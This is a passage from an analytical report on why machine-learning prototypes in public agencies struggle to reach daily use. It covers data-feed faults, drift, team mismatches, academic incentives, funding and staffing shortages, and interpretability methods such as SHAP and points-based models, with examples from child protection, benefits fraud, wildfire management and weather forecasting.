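| Live feed | 2020–21 | 0.767 |

The drop from the first row to the last is 0.011, which combines a gain of 0.005 between the two years and a loss of 0.016 between the two pipelines. The loss was not statistically significant, even though 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed between the pipelines at least once, most of them rarely. The feed also failed on 10 days, and for a few patients who were in hospital during the failures the two scores were far apart. Swapping in the research database's version of one group of inputs, the patients' earlier medications, raised the AUC by 0.018 in the first half of the trial, so the team knew where repairs would help most. The result is reassuring, but the researchers had built and checked a second pipeline to obtain it.

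Allegheny County in Pennsylvania discovered a fault in its tool only after the tool was in use. Since August 2016 the county has given its child-protection hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report that some of the live database queries wrongly returned zeros. Zero is a normal value for inputs such as the number of earlier referrals, so the tool kept producing scores. Most were equal or close to the correct ones. But workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn away a call if the predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, so a small error near that threshold could change whether they needed approval.

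The old scores were difficult to check because records had since changed. For example, the person whom staff first listed as the perpetrator might no longer be the one on file. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that faults like this are not uncommon but that disclosing them is rarer, and they praise the county for doing so.

### Drift

A feed that works perfectly can still deliver data unlike the data the model was trained on. In Michigan, the model ranked patients about as well from one year to the next, but its risk scores shifted, a change that monitoring only the AUC would have missed because the AUC measures ranking. Ötles and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none), where lower is better. It rose from 0.163 to 0.189, and nearly all of the rise came from the change of year. Fewer than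 1% of patients caught the infection, so the Brier score depends almost entirely on the risk scores of those who didn't, and its rise means that those risk scores had gone up. With an alarm threshold set on older data, the share of flagged patients who caught the infection fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

New laws and reporting habits can also cause drift. The Danish tool was trained on notifications from 2014 and 2015, and the number of notifications rose by 41.8% between 2015 and 2019, after lawmakers changed the rules on child protection. In the tool's formula, one more notification in the past 90 days adds 0.044 to the raw score, which typically moves a child up about two points in the middle of the ten-point scale. If part of the rise came from people reporting milder concerns, children in the pilot got higher scores than equally safe children would have had in 2015. Chor and colleagues add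 that legal definitions of abuse change and that some American states expunge old records, which alters the inputs for families whose circumstances have not changed.

Detecting drift by waiting for outcomes is slow; the Danish label, for example, takes six months to arrive. Meanwhile, a team can compare each week's inputs with the training data, including the share of zeros and blanks, the averages and the spread of scores. Checking for a sudden jump in zeros might have revealed Allegheny's fault early. Such checks can't establish whether the predictions have become worse. They also require current data, and the Brazilian team's file was last updated in April 2025, while citizens submitted 8,647 proposals between March and October of that year.

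### What data scientists, engineers and operators assume

The person who trains a model seldom builds the data feed or keeps it running. Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt (2019) blamed many failures on this division of work in *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems*. They were at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In their account, a data scientist trains the model, a software engineer builds it into a larger system, and operations staff run and monitor that system. Each relies on assumptions that the others don't know about, and in the public sector the three may well work for different organisations.

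Suppose the data scientist used −1 for kitchens whose complaint history was missing, but the engineer, who never heard about this, sends 0. The scores are then wrong, even though the model, the feed and the server each work as intended. The operators monitor whether the server responds, and nobody monitors accuracy because everyone thinks somebody else is doing it.

The 2019 paper set out a plan for a study, and the results appeared in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021), which identified 140 mismatches from interviews with 20 practitioners. The largest share of the missing information, 36%, concerned the trained model, most often because the data scientists had handed over no test cases or no description of its inputs and outputs. Another 16% concerned the computers the model would run on, and 15% its purpose. One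 data scientist described a typical assignment as "we have a lot of data. Go do some data science to it". When the researchers asked for contacts in all three roles, most interviewees couldn't name anyone on their team who worked in operations.

The study doesn't show what share of failures comes from mismatches, because it excluded every problem that sharing information could not have solved, including a shortage of data. The interviewees were also the researchers' own contacts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024) reports that the institute has since turned the findings into eight standard descriptions that a computer can read and compare, with an open-source tool for detecting conflicts. Such a description could have caught the −1, but it would be less useful where nobody has yet decided what the model is for.

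### Fifteen months on a Brazilian project

That was one of the difficulties at Brasil Participativo, which two studies described from the inside. Managers could not read tens of thousands of proposals, so the data scientists first used software that groups texts by topic. They later switched to a classifier that assigns each proposal to one of about 36 themes from a government vocabulary.

The classifier needed labelled examples, and experts had little time to provide them. The team used a small language model to label 10,186 proposals, which took about 95 minutes, and relied on those labels for about six months. Three experts then labelled a sample of 200. At least two of them agreed on a theme for 159 proposals, and the language model had assigned the same theme to only half of those. Ferreira and Rocha report an accuracy of about 67% for their best classifier, but they tested it against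 the language model's labels, so the figure mostly measures how closely the classifier matches the language model. A newer language model might do much better, though the team would still need the experts' sample to check its labels.

One design had a model for common themes and another for rare ones. In the first tests they were 77% and 75% accurate, but each model received only proposals of its own kind, which required knowing the right answer in advance. When the team simulated live use, every proposal went to the common-theme model, which was overconfident and kept many that belonged to the other. Accuracy fell to 53%, below the 66% of a single ordinary model.

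Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, followed the same project from January 2025 to March 2026. They interviewed six participants and used 43 documents and pieces of code to reconstruct 95 requirements and criteria that the classifier had to meet. Only 38 of the 95 (40%) were stated as requirements or criteria in a task description or meeting note, and none of the 17 success criteria were.

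The most important missing requirement was the list of themes. A draft of the list had passed through several hands and seemed nearly finished when somebody rejected it as "not at all what I want". The team settled on the government vocabulary because it was available and officials would accept it, although the director of the body that commissioned the platform called it the language of the administration and not of citizens. Many requirements emerged when people saw the model's output, because they could reject a bad theme on sight even if they couldn't say in advance what a useful one was.

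Other problems appeared when engineers tried to connect the classifier to the platform. The product team expected three themes with a score for each and received one theme with three scores. The data scientists had developed the model on graphics processors, but the state-owned company hosting the platform had none, so the model had to run on ordinary processors. Labelling existing proposals required writing to a protected table for which the team had no credentials. Better documentation could have prevented the first problem. The other two also depended on an organisation over which the team had little authority.

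Ferreira and colleagues describe rework and delay, including a long negotiation over graphics processors and a release that the electoral calendar blocked, but they give no monetary figure for these problems. Senior officials had approved the AI work without making it a priority, so nobody with enough power pushed to remove the obstacles. By contrast, a WhatsApp integration reportedly got its contract quickly once a new administration wanted it.

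An engineer on the team was first author of both studies and interviewed colleagues for the second, which gave unusual access but may have softened some answers. The 40% figure also depends on how one divides and counts requirements. The 2025 paper mentions a recent "production service", but the later study found no evidence that the classifier had gone live on the platform. Participants used the word "production" for different things, and one said nobody had ever evaluated whether the classification was useful.

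## Incentives, staff and money in universities and agencies

Senior officials approved the Brazilian classifier but did not make it a priority. Many prototypes are in the same position because neither researchers nor officials get much credit for finishing them. University researchers need new results they can publish before their grant runs out, while agencies need a service that works every day, and their officials have to explain any errors to ministers, auditors and the press. A prototype can therefore meet the researchers' needs while leaving the agency with most of the work and no budget for it.

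### What earns a researcher credit

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a few large conferences, so the reviewers for those conferences strongly influence what researchers work on. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) examined 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 148 that contained experiments, 34 used only synthetic data or datasets from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. Only one paper explained what its results meant for the field its data came from. Wagstaff, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also saw no sign that research using the archive's well-known mushroom dataset had affected mycology.

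In her account, researchers who want to have an effect must first find a problem that machine learning could help with and work out what data it needs. They then choose or invent an algorithm, measure its performance, interpret the results with experts and persuade people to use the model. Reviewers gave credit almost entirely for the algorithm and the measurements, because they wanted a "machine learning contribution" and often took that to mean a new algorithm or piece of theory. Under such rules, a researcher who spends a year linking a food authority's complaints to its licences has nothing to submit, while a colleague who downloads the linked data and raises the AUC by 0.01 may be able to publish a paper.

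Some researchers still continued their work after publication. Wagstaff mentions a team that worked with doctors on detecting oxygen deprivation in unborn babies. Their model caught half the cases early enough to intervene, with a false-positive rate of 7.5%, and the team went on to prepare clinical trials.

Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, found much the same incentives twelve years later. They report that reviewers still ask for tests on the standard datasets, dismiss whole fields such as agriculture as niche, and complain that methods are too simple. The last complaint is a particular problem for public agencies, since a simple model is usually easier to run and repair. In many tasks that use satellite images, a random forest works better than more elaborate and prestigious neural networks. When a simple new method does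 very well, according to Rolnick and colleagues, reviewers surprisingly often assume that somebody must have tried it already.

Academic careers depend on publications, and applied researchers tend to publish fewer papers because they have to collect and clean their own data. Hiring committees also often don't know how to judge their work. Many senior people in applied machine learning moved into it only after they had secured a job and a reputation. Students practise on data that others have prepared. When they ask about careers, they usually ask "Academia or industry?", which leaves out the many public-sector jobs in weather, transport and energy.

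Rolnick and colleagues argue from experience rather than from a count of rejected papers, and as applied researchers they would benefit from the changes they propose. But the conferences seem to have accepted much of their complaint. ICML listed application-driven machine learning among its topics for 2026, provided the work also interests the machine-learning community. NeurIPS, another leading conference, announced on its blog a "Use-Inspired" category for papers that design methods around a specific real-world need (NeurIPS, 2026). It tells reviewers of these papers to check that the need existed before the research, to welcome unusual datasets and to accept new combinations of old methods.

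Researchers can now get credit for choosing a real problem and fitting a method to it, but they still don't need anyone to use the result. The NeurIPS reviewing criteria don't mention adoption, and the conference's two example papers are about estimating the height of forest canopies and imitating a global climate model. That is reasonable for a scientific conference, but it means someone still has to give up months of research time to persuade an agency and train its staff.

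### What an official has to answer for

The DWP, the British benefits department that dropped the prototypes described earlier, serves around 23 million people and spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025–26. In an October 2026 report on how the department handles innovation, the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found valuable experiments but stressed that they must not compromise reliable payments or the protection of personal data. Few people outside the office will notice if a new tool saves each clerk five minutes, but some claimants can't buy food if it delays payments by a week.

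This makes caution sensible, though it can go too far. The auditors concluded that the department had more to do before staff would feel confident trying new things within clear limits. Civil Service World's *DWP boss* reports that Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, agreed with an MP that government might benefit from treating failure as a chance to learn instead of assigning blame. He added that the MP's own committee had a part in this. That is fair, because officials know they may have to defend a failed trial there.

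Officials can also have a reason to overpromise. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, criticised optimistic projections such as a supposed £45 billion a year in productivity savings from digitisation. The committee argued that such projections encourage the belief that over-optimism will be rewarded more than honesty. An official who has already announced savings from a pilot has little to gain from a field test that might show there were none.

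### A fire-danger system that took decades to build

Forest-fire agencies in Canada offer an example of research that reached daily use. McFayden, George and colleagues (2022), in *A case-study of wildland fire management knowledge exchange*, interviewed 11 practitioners and three researchers who had helped develop the Canadian Forest Fire Danger Rating System or bring it into use in Ontario. The system, which isn't machine learning, uses weather readings to calculate how dry the forest floor is. It then estimates how fast and how fiercely a fire would spread, using models that scientists derived largely from experimental burns. Every Canadian fire agency has used the system, and the first part has been in service for more than fifty years.

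The interviewees rated nine factors that might have helped. Communication ranked first, and ten of the 14 called it very important, but the ratings differed little. One person said they could have given every factor the top mark. In the interviews, people remembered phone calls, visits and shared days in the field as more useful than formal meetings. Ontario's fire staff had helped carry out the experimental burns, so they had seen where the numbers came from. The agencies also had no comparable system to give up.

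One interviewee said that a project needs "cash, commitment and capacity", meaning money, the will to see it through, and people who are ready when the science is. The Canadian project had all three for an unusually long time. Its lead researchers worked for the Canadian Forest Service, a federal body that treated the work as a high priority. The programme of large experimental burns ran from the 1960s to the 1990s. The moisture and weather index came out in 1969–70, but the part that predicts fire behaviour wasn't released until 1992. A university team on a three-year grant would have had to renew it many times.

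The study is limited because McFayden and colleagues looked only at a success and interviewed people who had contributed to it. Failed projects may also have involved many friendly phone calls. But the interviews do describe what the work involved, and very little of it would have counted as a machine-learning contribution.

### Who uses a wildfire dashboard

A newer American tool had a shorter path into service and a more mixed reception. The US Forest Service created Risk Management Assistance in 2016 to reduce unnecessary danger to firefighters. In the 2017 and 2018 fire seasons, the agency sent teams of experienced managers and analysts to large fires to advise the people in charge. It later dropped the travelling teams, and in 2020 it built a public online dashboard to bring the maps and analyses to more fires.

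*The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management* (Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues, 2025) describes seven commonly used Risk Management Assistance products and identifies only one, Potential Control Locations, as machine learning. That model learns from the places where crews contained past fires, using inputs such as the distance to roads and ridges, and estimates where a fire could be stopped. The Suppression Difficulty Index combines modelled fire behaviour with terrain and access. Other products show the danger from dead standing trees, the travel time to a hospital by road or on foot, or the date when the fire season usually ends. Local staff also use the machine-learning map in workshops before the season to divide the land into planning areas, so the model can affect decisions even when nobody opens it during a fire.

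The researchers received 94 usable survey responses about the 2021 season, covering 69 fires, more than half of those where anyone used the dashboard. They also interviewed 14 people who had worked on two fires in 2022. Most respondents found the tools accurate, relevant and easy to interpret. Adoption depended heavily on who was using the tools and who was in charge. People who had used the dashboard before were more willing to use it again, especially if they had seen a fire stop roughly where the map suggested it would. Others had no training in it, partly because the national body that sets standard fire courses didn't offer any. A sceptical incident commander or operations chief could keep the dashboard out of a whole team's planning.

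Emergencies led some people to look for new tools, because recent fires had behaved unlike anything they knew, while others fell back on familiar methods because they were under stress. Fire managers in the United States must record decisions on large fires in an official system separate from the dashboard, so analysts had to move between two websites during an incident. The official system added some of the dashboard's products in 2025, including Potential Control Locations, but Beeton and colleagues had no data yet on whether this helped.

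Some refusals were justified because the dashboard's two main maps, to keep data production simple, assume fixed weather conditions instead of using the day's forecast. In mild weather, they could show a line as nearly impossible to hold when a crew could have held it. In other cases, one official complained, people rejected the analysis in favour of local experience and built a line that either burned over or was never used.

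Respondents most wanted help from people. Most supported dedicated funding for qualified analysts, and one incident commander explained that many team members manage fires on top of a day job in which they never use such tools. The Forest Service had provided this kind of help through its travelling teams. Moving to a website let it reach more fires but removed the coaching that many users turned out to need.

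These results probably make the dashboard look more popular than it was. The respondents were likely early adopters, and nobody knows how many people saw the survey but did not respond. The programme's leaders helped design the questions, and the Forest Service paid for the study. The ratings also cover the tools as a group, so they don't indicate whether managers trusted the machine-learning map more or less than the others. People may also like a tool without acting on it. Beeton and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which the officials responsible for fires found the analyses useful but did not change their decisions in response.

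### Who pays after the grant ends

A research grant typically pays for a researcher's time and some computing until a fixed date. After that, somebody has to pay for the server, repair the data feed when a form changes, answer users' questions and retrain the model when its predictions become less accurate. Wagstaff repeats a saying that machine-learning solutions come "packaged in a Ph.D.", because maintaining one takes the same expertise as setting it up. Once the doctoral student graduates, the agency has to hire someone with similar skills or pay a company.

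Public agencies find it hard to hire technical staff. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, reports that about half the jobs advertised in British civil-service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. Technical architects, who design computer systems, faced a pay gap of 35% with the private sector, or about £30,000 a year. Digital and data staff made up 5.4% of the civil service, compared with 8 to 12% of the workforce in private companies. The science and technology department told the committee that government relied too much on outside firms for the more technical roles, which a model in daily use depends on.

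The agency's computers may also be a problem. A *legacy system* is old software or hardware that is no longer supported or can't easily be updated. The department estimated that 28% of central government's systems were legacy in 2024. The government had promised repair plans for the 72 riskiest ones by 2025, but repairs to 21 of them still had no funding. Money that the Treasury had set aside for such work had too often gone to other things. A research team can get round an old database by asking for an export, but a model in operational use depends on the database every day. The team that runs the model rarely has the authority or the money to replace the database.

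Buying a finished product avoids some of these problems and creates others. According to the Public Accounts Committee, technology companies have moved from one-off sales to subscriptions, and government purchasing has not kept up. This matters for a prototype because a grant or an innovation fund can cover a single purchase, but an annual fee has to come from the running budget, which also pays inspectors' salaries. Suppliers, charities and academics also warned the committee that a few large companies dominate the market and that departments can become locked in. If the supplier controls the model, the data feed and the only staff who understand them, the agency may have to start again if it ends the contract.

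The head of the Cabinet Office told the Public Accounts Committee that small and medium-sized companies received 42% of spending through G-Cloud, the government's main catalogue of online services, in 2023–24 (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The catalogue covers far more than AI, however.

Agencies could save money by learning from each other's trials. In a National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, published in 2024, 70% were piloting or planning AI tools and 37% had put at least one into use. Yet the committee found no systematic way of collecting lessons from the pilots, so departments could pay to repeat each other's failed trials. Officials said they were testing an online "AI Knowledge Hub" for sharing advice.

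The committee gathered much of this from surveys and officials' testimony about AI in general. Sarah Munby, then the top official at the science and technology department, told the inquiry that without the right talent, procurement and funding, "it does not matter how much you do on making some AI". This evidence shows that staff, working systems and money were short, but not how many predictive models failed for lack of them. The shortages have lasted. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed legacy systems and supplier lock-in among the main barriers, and said that poor data on digital spending kept the government from making informed decisions.

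### The upkeep of a benefit-fraud model

One of the DWP's models shows what maintenance can involve after a successful launch. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first regular payment. The department used to require a face-to-face meeting. After it let people apply online, auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in a year and a half, worth £98 million to £147 million. In 2021 the department introduced the model, which scores each request before payment and sends the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay.

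Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the Department for Work and Pensions' anti-fraud model for Universal Credit needs retraining after nearly five years in use. The department's analysis concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". It was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over than younger ones, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. It also referred foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected about the same share of referred requests from both groups. The age result is the clearer sign of a technical fault, because it means staff were spending time on the wrong cases. The department plans to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis.

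Retraining the model on new data brings back the problem of selective labels, because the model now helps decide which requests staff examine. To correct for this, the department would need staff to check some low-scoring requests as well, which costs money and delays payments to people who have most likely done nothing wrong.

Whether the upkeep is worth paying for depends on figures that the department hasn't given. It says the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a referral. A simple account of the benefit would be

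net saving = n·s − (n/p)·c − M

where n is the number of rejected requests, s the average amount saved on each, p the share of referrals that staff reject, c the cost of one review, and M the cost of building and maintaining the model. With n at 7,000, s is at most about £714. Suppose, purely for illustration, that staff reject one referral in five and that a review costs £20. The 35,000 reviews would then cost £700,000, leaving at most £4.3 million over three years, or about £1.4 million a year, to cover M. A small team could run a model for that. A large contract could easily cost more.

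When journalists asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost, the department did not say. A spokesperson replied that the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk" but, in the statement Trendall quotes, did not say what it was better than. The benefit may be larger than the direct savings if the model deters people from attempting fraud, or smaller because staff might have caught some of the 7,000 without a referral. The department credits its wider controls with preventing far more fraud than the model found. By 2024–25, annual losses on advances had fallen to somewhere between zero and £60 million.

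Unlike most research prototypes, this model had a large department that wanted it, used it and kept it running. Even so, nearly five years passed before the department publicly committed to retraining it, and outsiders still can't tell whether it has paid for itself.

### Many inventors and few bodies that fund and test

In American wildfire management, the gap between research and upkeep has kept many tools at the pilot stage. *Accelerating Technological Innovation Across the U.S. Wildfire Management System* (Roberts, Schmid and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study based on published research and interviews, divides the organisations involved into innovators, users and "accelerators", which provide funding, share information and arrange pilot tests. The study found many innovators and some very committed individuals, but few accelerators.

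Machine-learning prototypes for fire management often fail to reach operational use partly because so many organisations share responsibility for fires. Federal agencies, states, counties, tribes, companies and charities have separate budgets, and the sums available for new technology are mostly too small for a large or long project. A county that wants a better risk map may be able to afford a trial but not the development, and it has little reason to pay for testing that mainly benefits its neighbours.

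Money also goes mostly to fighting fires that are already burning. Companies therefore have a better market for a tool that helps crews contain a fire than for one that shows where clearing brush would prevent the most damage over ten years. The second tool might do more good, but its benefits come several budgets and perhaps an election later, and it is hard to demonstrate that a fire was prevented.

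Roberts and colleagues recommend a new coordinating body called a network administrative organization. Its board would be drawn from the groups involved, and its core funding would be federal, though it could also accept donations. It would look for promising technology, bring developers and fire services together, fund research and offer prizes for solving specific problems. It would also try to attract private investors and make sure that prevention got a share of the money. Two alternatives in the research literature are a consortium run jointly by its members and a network led by one existing organization.

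The researchers took ideas from four American innovation bodies, including the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military adopt commercial technology, and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies. The comparison is limited because the military is a single, very large customer that can buy thousands of units if it likes a prototype. The proposed wildfire coordinator would have to convince fire services one at a time, and many of them have no technical staff. It could improve matters by paying for the tests that nobody funds now, but most of its proposed tasks help a tool reach its first users. Unless its federal money also covered hosting and support, those costs would fall on the same small budgets as before.

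### Is a lack of training the main barrier?

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) attributes the problem to a lack of staff training, which is much cheaper to fix. It describes two internal control offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District, where staff used general-purpose chatbots to help draft and summarise documents. Gomes designed a 20-hour course on how the models work, how to write instructions for them, which tasks they suit, and what data-protection law allows. In the health department's office, the average time to process a case fell by 18.2%, from nearly 18 days in 2023 to a little under 15 in 2024. In the economic development department's office, it fell by 50% in 2025, and the number of technical reports rose by 85%. The staff used free versions of commercial products, so the offices needed no software budget.

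The figures come from the government's official case-tracking system, and gains of this size would matter to any office. But neither office had a comparison group, so the figures don't show that training caused the gains, let alone that a lack of training was the main barrier. The health office's improvement may partly reflect a reorganisation, since a decree set up a new advisory unit there in late 2023. In August 2023 the office had also received a sudden batch of cases about to expire, which makes that year an unusual one to compare with.

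Gomes also states that he designed the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the report on which the first case relies. This raises a question of bias, but it also means that both offices had a manager who badly wanted the method to work. In the American dashboard study, support from leaders was one of the things that made people adopt a tool. In the Brazilian cases, the effect of the course can't be separated from the effect of a determined boss, or from that of the customised chatbots, loaded with the relevant laws and documents, that Gomes calls the key tool of the method.

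To show that lack of training is the main barrier, researchers would have to compare offices given only the tools with offices given the tools and the course, and then compare training with other remedies, such as better data or more staff. The closest evidence from Britain is the National Audit Office survey, in which 70% of government bodies said difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier, and 62% said the same of access to good data. Most bodies appear to face more than one problem, and a short course would do little to improve recruitment, retention or access to data.

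Training probably matters most when a tool already works and people can use it without anyone else's permission. A clerk can open a chatbot in a browser, so not knowing how to use it may well be the main obstacle. A model that ranks families or factories by risk also needs a live feed of confidential records and someone responsible for it. Data scientists on the Brasil Participativo project waited months for database credentials, and training them would not have solved that problem. The American fire managers did need training, but they also needed maps that changed with the weather and analysts with time to explain them.

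### Whether ready-made AI has moved the bottleneck

Free chatbots have removed the old obstacle of obtaining a tool, at least for drafting. The Brazilian offices didn't have to build a model, buy a licence or wait for a research partner. If a similar change had happened across public services, agencies would now have plenty of tools to choose from, and the remaining difficulties would be in adopting them.

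Emergency management is similar. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, found 1,179 products with AI features that might help agencies prepare for disasters and respond to them. About half were designed for emergency management or had a documented use in it, and more than 40% were general-purpose products. But adoption was still at an early stage. The most persistent constraints were funding, staff, computing capacity and procurement, which researchers in the field have described for decades.

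Many of the products also leave buyers with work they might have hoped to avoid. Most cover only a narrow part of the job, so an emergency office would have to combine several. One in five needs another product to function, and most need technical integration, a steady supply of data and a constant internet connection, which a disaster may cut off. Few companies publish their prices. An office with two employees can hardly compare a thousand products on all these points. Jensen and colleagues suggest an independent service that would test products and publish buying guides, as consumer magazines do for washing machines.

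This is reasonable evidence that having many products available doesn't remove the shortage of money and staff. It is weaker evidence that the bottleneck has moved, because the shortages predate the products. Utilities, charities and public health agencies seem to be further ahead than emergency offices, but mainly in administration and communication, where a general-purpose model needs the least connection to an agency's own records.

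The effect of AI-written code is harder to judge because none of these studies measured it. Such code should speed up programming tasks, such as rebuilding a data feed or adapting a model to ordinary processors. One capable engineer might then be able to maintain a model that once needed a team. But the DWP would still need staff to check a sample of low-scoring requests before it could retrain its fraud model properly, because programming can't supply the outcomes of those requests.

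## What decision-makers need to understand about a model

Officials may not use a model they don't trust, even if it works and has someone to maintain it. Many researchers suspect that the problem is often poor *interpretability*, which is how well a person can understand why a model makes its predictions. But people who ask to understand a model may want any of four things, and a technique that provides one may not help with the others.

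### Four kinds of understanding

An inspector who receives a model's ranked list of kitchens needs to know how well the model performs in situations familiar to her. If she mostly visits market stalls, a record of how often the model was right about stalls will help her much more than its precision for the whole country. She doesn't have to see the model's formula, just as she can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works.

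She also needs to know what data the model uses and what it lacks. If it has no information about changes of ownership, she should allow for them herself. If it already counts complaints, she shouldn't adjust for them again. The mathematical account of explanations in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recognizes that the decision-maker may have information the model lacks, such as what a doctor can see by looking at the patient.

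A decision-maker sometimes needs to know why the model gave a particular kitchen its score. If a kitchen she knows is spotless tops the list, someone may have merged its record with that of the restaurant upstairs.

Finally, the decision-maker may have to give reasons to the person affected, such as an owner who asks why he is being inspected for the third time this year. In two experiments on police services, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) found that explanations of any kind raised citizens' trust, perhaps because people saw the government making an effort. *When AI Becomes Your Boss* (Journal of Management Studies) describes a test with 1,107 food-delivery workers in China, who responded well when they learned what they could change to get a better result next time. But people may also accept a wrong explanation, so their acceptance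 doesn't show that the explanation is accurate.

An agency can meet the first two needs with test results and a plain description of the data. To explain individual scores, it can use a model simple enough to read or compute explanations for a complex one.

### A model simple enough to read

The kitchen formula with the weights −3, 0.8 and 0.5 is easy to turn into points. Multiplying the last two weights by ten gives 8 points for each earlier violation and 5 for each year since the last visit. The inspector then looks up the total:

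| Points | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 73% |

A kitchen gets 16 points for two earlier violations and 10 for going two years without a visit. The total of 26 corresponds to a risk of 40%. If the inspector knows that a clerk entered one of the violations twice, she can subtract 8 points, and the risk falls to 23%. She can also see that the score does not include changes of ownership, and she can tell the owner exactly how the score was calculated.

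A model that adds up a short list of points can't capture complicated patterns, for instance if complaints are a bad sign only in kitchens with old equipment. An agency can backtest a simple model and a more complex one on the same records to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using the simple one. Researchers chose a simple model for one child-protection trial. Even a readable model still reflects any bias in the inspection records.

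### An explanation computed afterwards

The other option is to keep the complex model and have a second program work out how much each input contributed to a score. A popular method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and SHAP divides up the difference between one case's score and the average:

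score of this case − average score = sum of the contributions of all inputs

To find an input's contribution, the program adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected score changes when it adds that input. It then averages these changes over every possible order of adding the inputs.

Suppose a complex model uses only earlier violations and complaints, and scores a kitchen at 40% when the average is 10%. Kitchens with the same number of violations score 20% on average, and those with the same number of complaints score 16%. If the program starts with violations, violations add 10 percentage points and complaints add another 20. If it starts with complaints, complaints add 6 and violations add 24. Each factor's contribution is its average over the two orders, which is 17 points for violations and 13 for complaints.

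Now suppose the developer adds a column for fines, and every violation leads to exactly one fine. The column contains no new information and the kitchen still scores 40%, but the explanation changes:

| Input | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier violations | +17 | +7.3 |
| Complaints | +13 | +15.3 |
| Fines | not included | +7.3 |
| Total | +30 | +30 |

Complaints now top the list, so an inspector who reads only the first line would think they were the main problem. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, warn that related columns can push a legally protected characteristic down the list in the same way, making it look less important than it is. They also point out that SHAP compares each case with an average that may not resemble any real case.

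SHAP lists the factors that influenced a model's score. If a model that predicts unemployment lists "over 56" as a factor, the person's age raised the score. The most tempting mistake is to read such factors as causes and conclude that age will keep this person out of work, which SHAP can't establish.

A language model's explanation can read well and still be wrong. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) found that a general-purpose model explaining loan decisions often gave reasons that sounded logical but didn't support its prediction. Further training tied the reasons more closely to the facts of each case, and three experts rated the new explanations higher. Two of them found these explanations somewhat more useful than their current practice, while the third saw no real difference. Their ratings don't show whether the explanations would lead to better loan decisions.

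### What weather forecasters asked for

Between October 2021 and May 2022, Cains, Wirz and colleagues, in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service. Each forecaster looked at one of two prototypes. One was a random forest that predicts large hail. The other was a neural network that predicts whether a storm will be a supercell (a storm with a rotating updraft), part of an organised line, or disorganised. The forecasters read a short description, rated the prototype's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, and then read about six of its features, saying how each affected their trust. Four of the topics were the same for both prototypes:

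| Information about | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Modelling technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training (14 answers) | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |

All nine forecasters who reviewed the storm-type model said that being able to explore its output on an interactive website raised their trust in it. Initial trust ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three people declined to give one because they knew too little. Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

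In a survey before the interviews, at least half of the forecasters called it essential to know how well a model's past forecasts had matched what happened, when the model tends to fail, and which inputs it uses. They also wanted to compare it with observations and with other models. They mostly wanted explanations of how the model calculates its output to be part of forecaster training, because nobody has time to study that while a storm is approaching.

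The forecasters disagreed about how much of a model's inner workings they needed to know. One said that if a model performed well they would "latch on to it right away". Another distrusted black boxes and wanted to understand a model and see it working, but said the details would matter less once they trusted it. That forecaster's rating of the hail model rose from 2 to 8, but they still wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further.

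Forecasters gave these ratings after reading about a model, without having to issue a warning based on it. Almost everything they read raised their trust, which may partly reflect politeness towards the interviewers, whose colleagues had built the prototypes. The storm-type model also filled a gap, and forecasters said at once that it could be useful, whereas the hail model resembled a product they already had.

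Forecasters and developers may also mean different things by an "explainable" model. *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) presents preliminary results from more than 25 interviews. Developers tended to think of technical properties, while forecasters thought about their own experience with a tool and how it would fit into their conversations with colleagues and emergency managers. A developer who is asked for an explainable model and provides a chart of SHAP values may therefore not be giving forecasters what they asked for.

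### What the AI label did, and what worried forecasters

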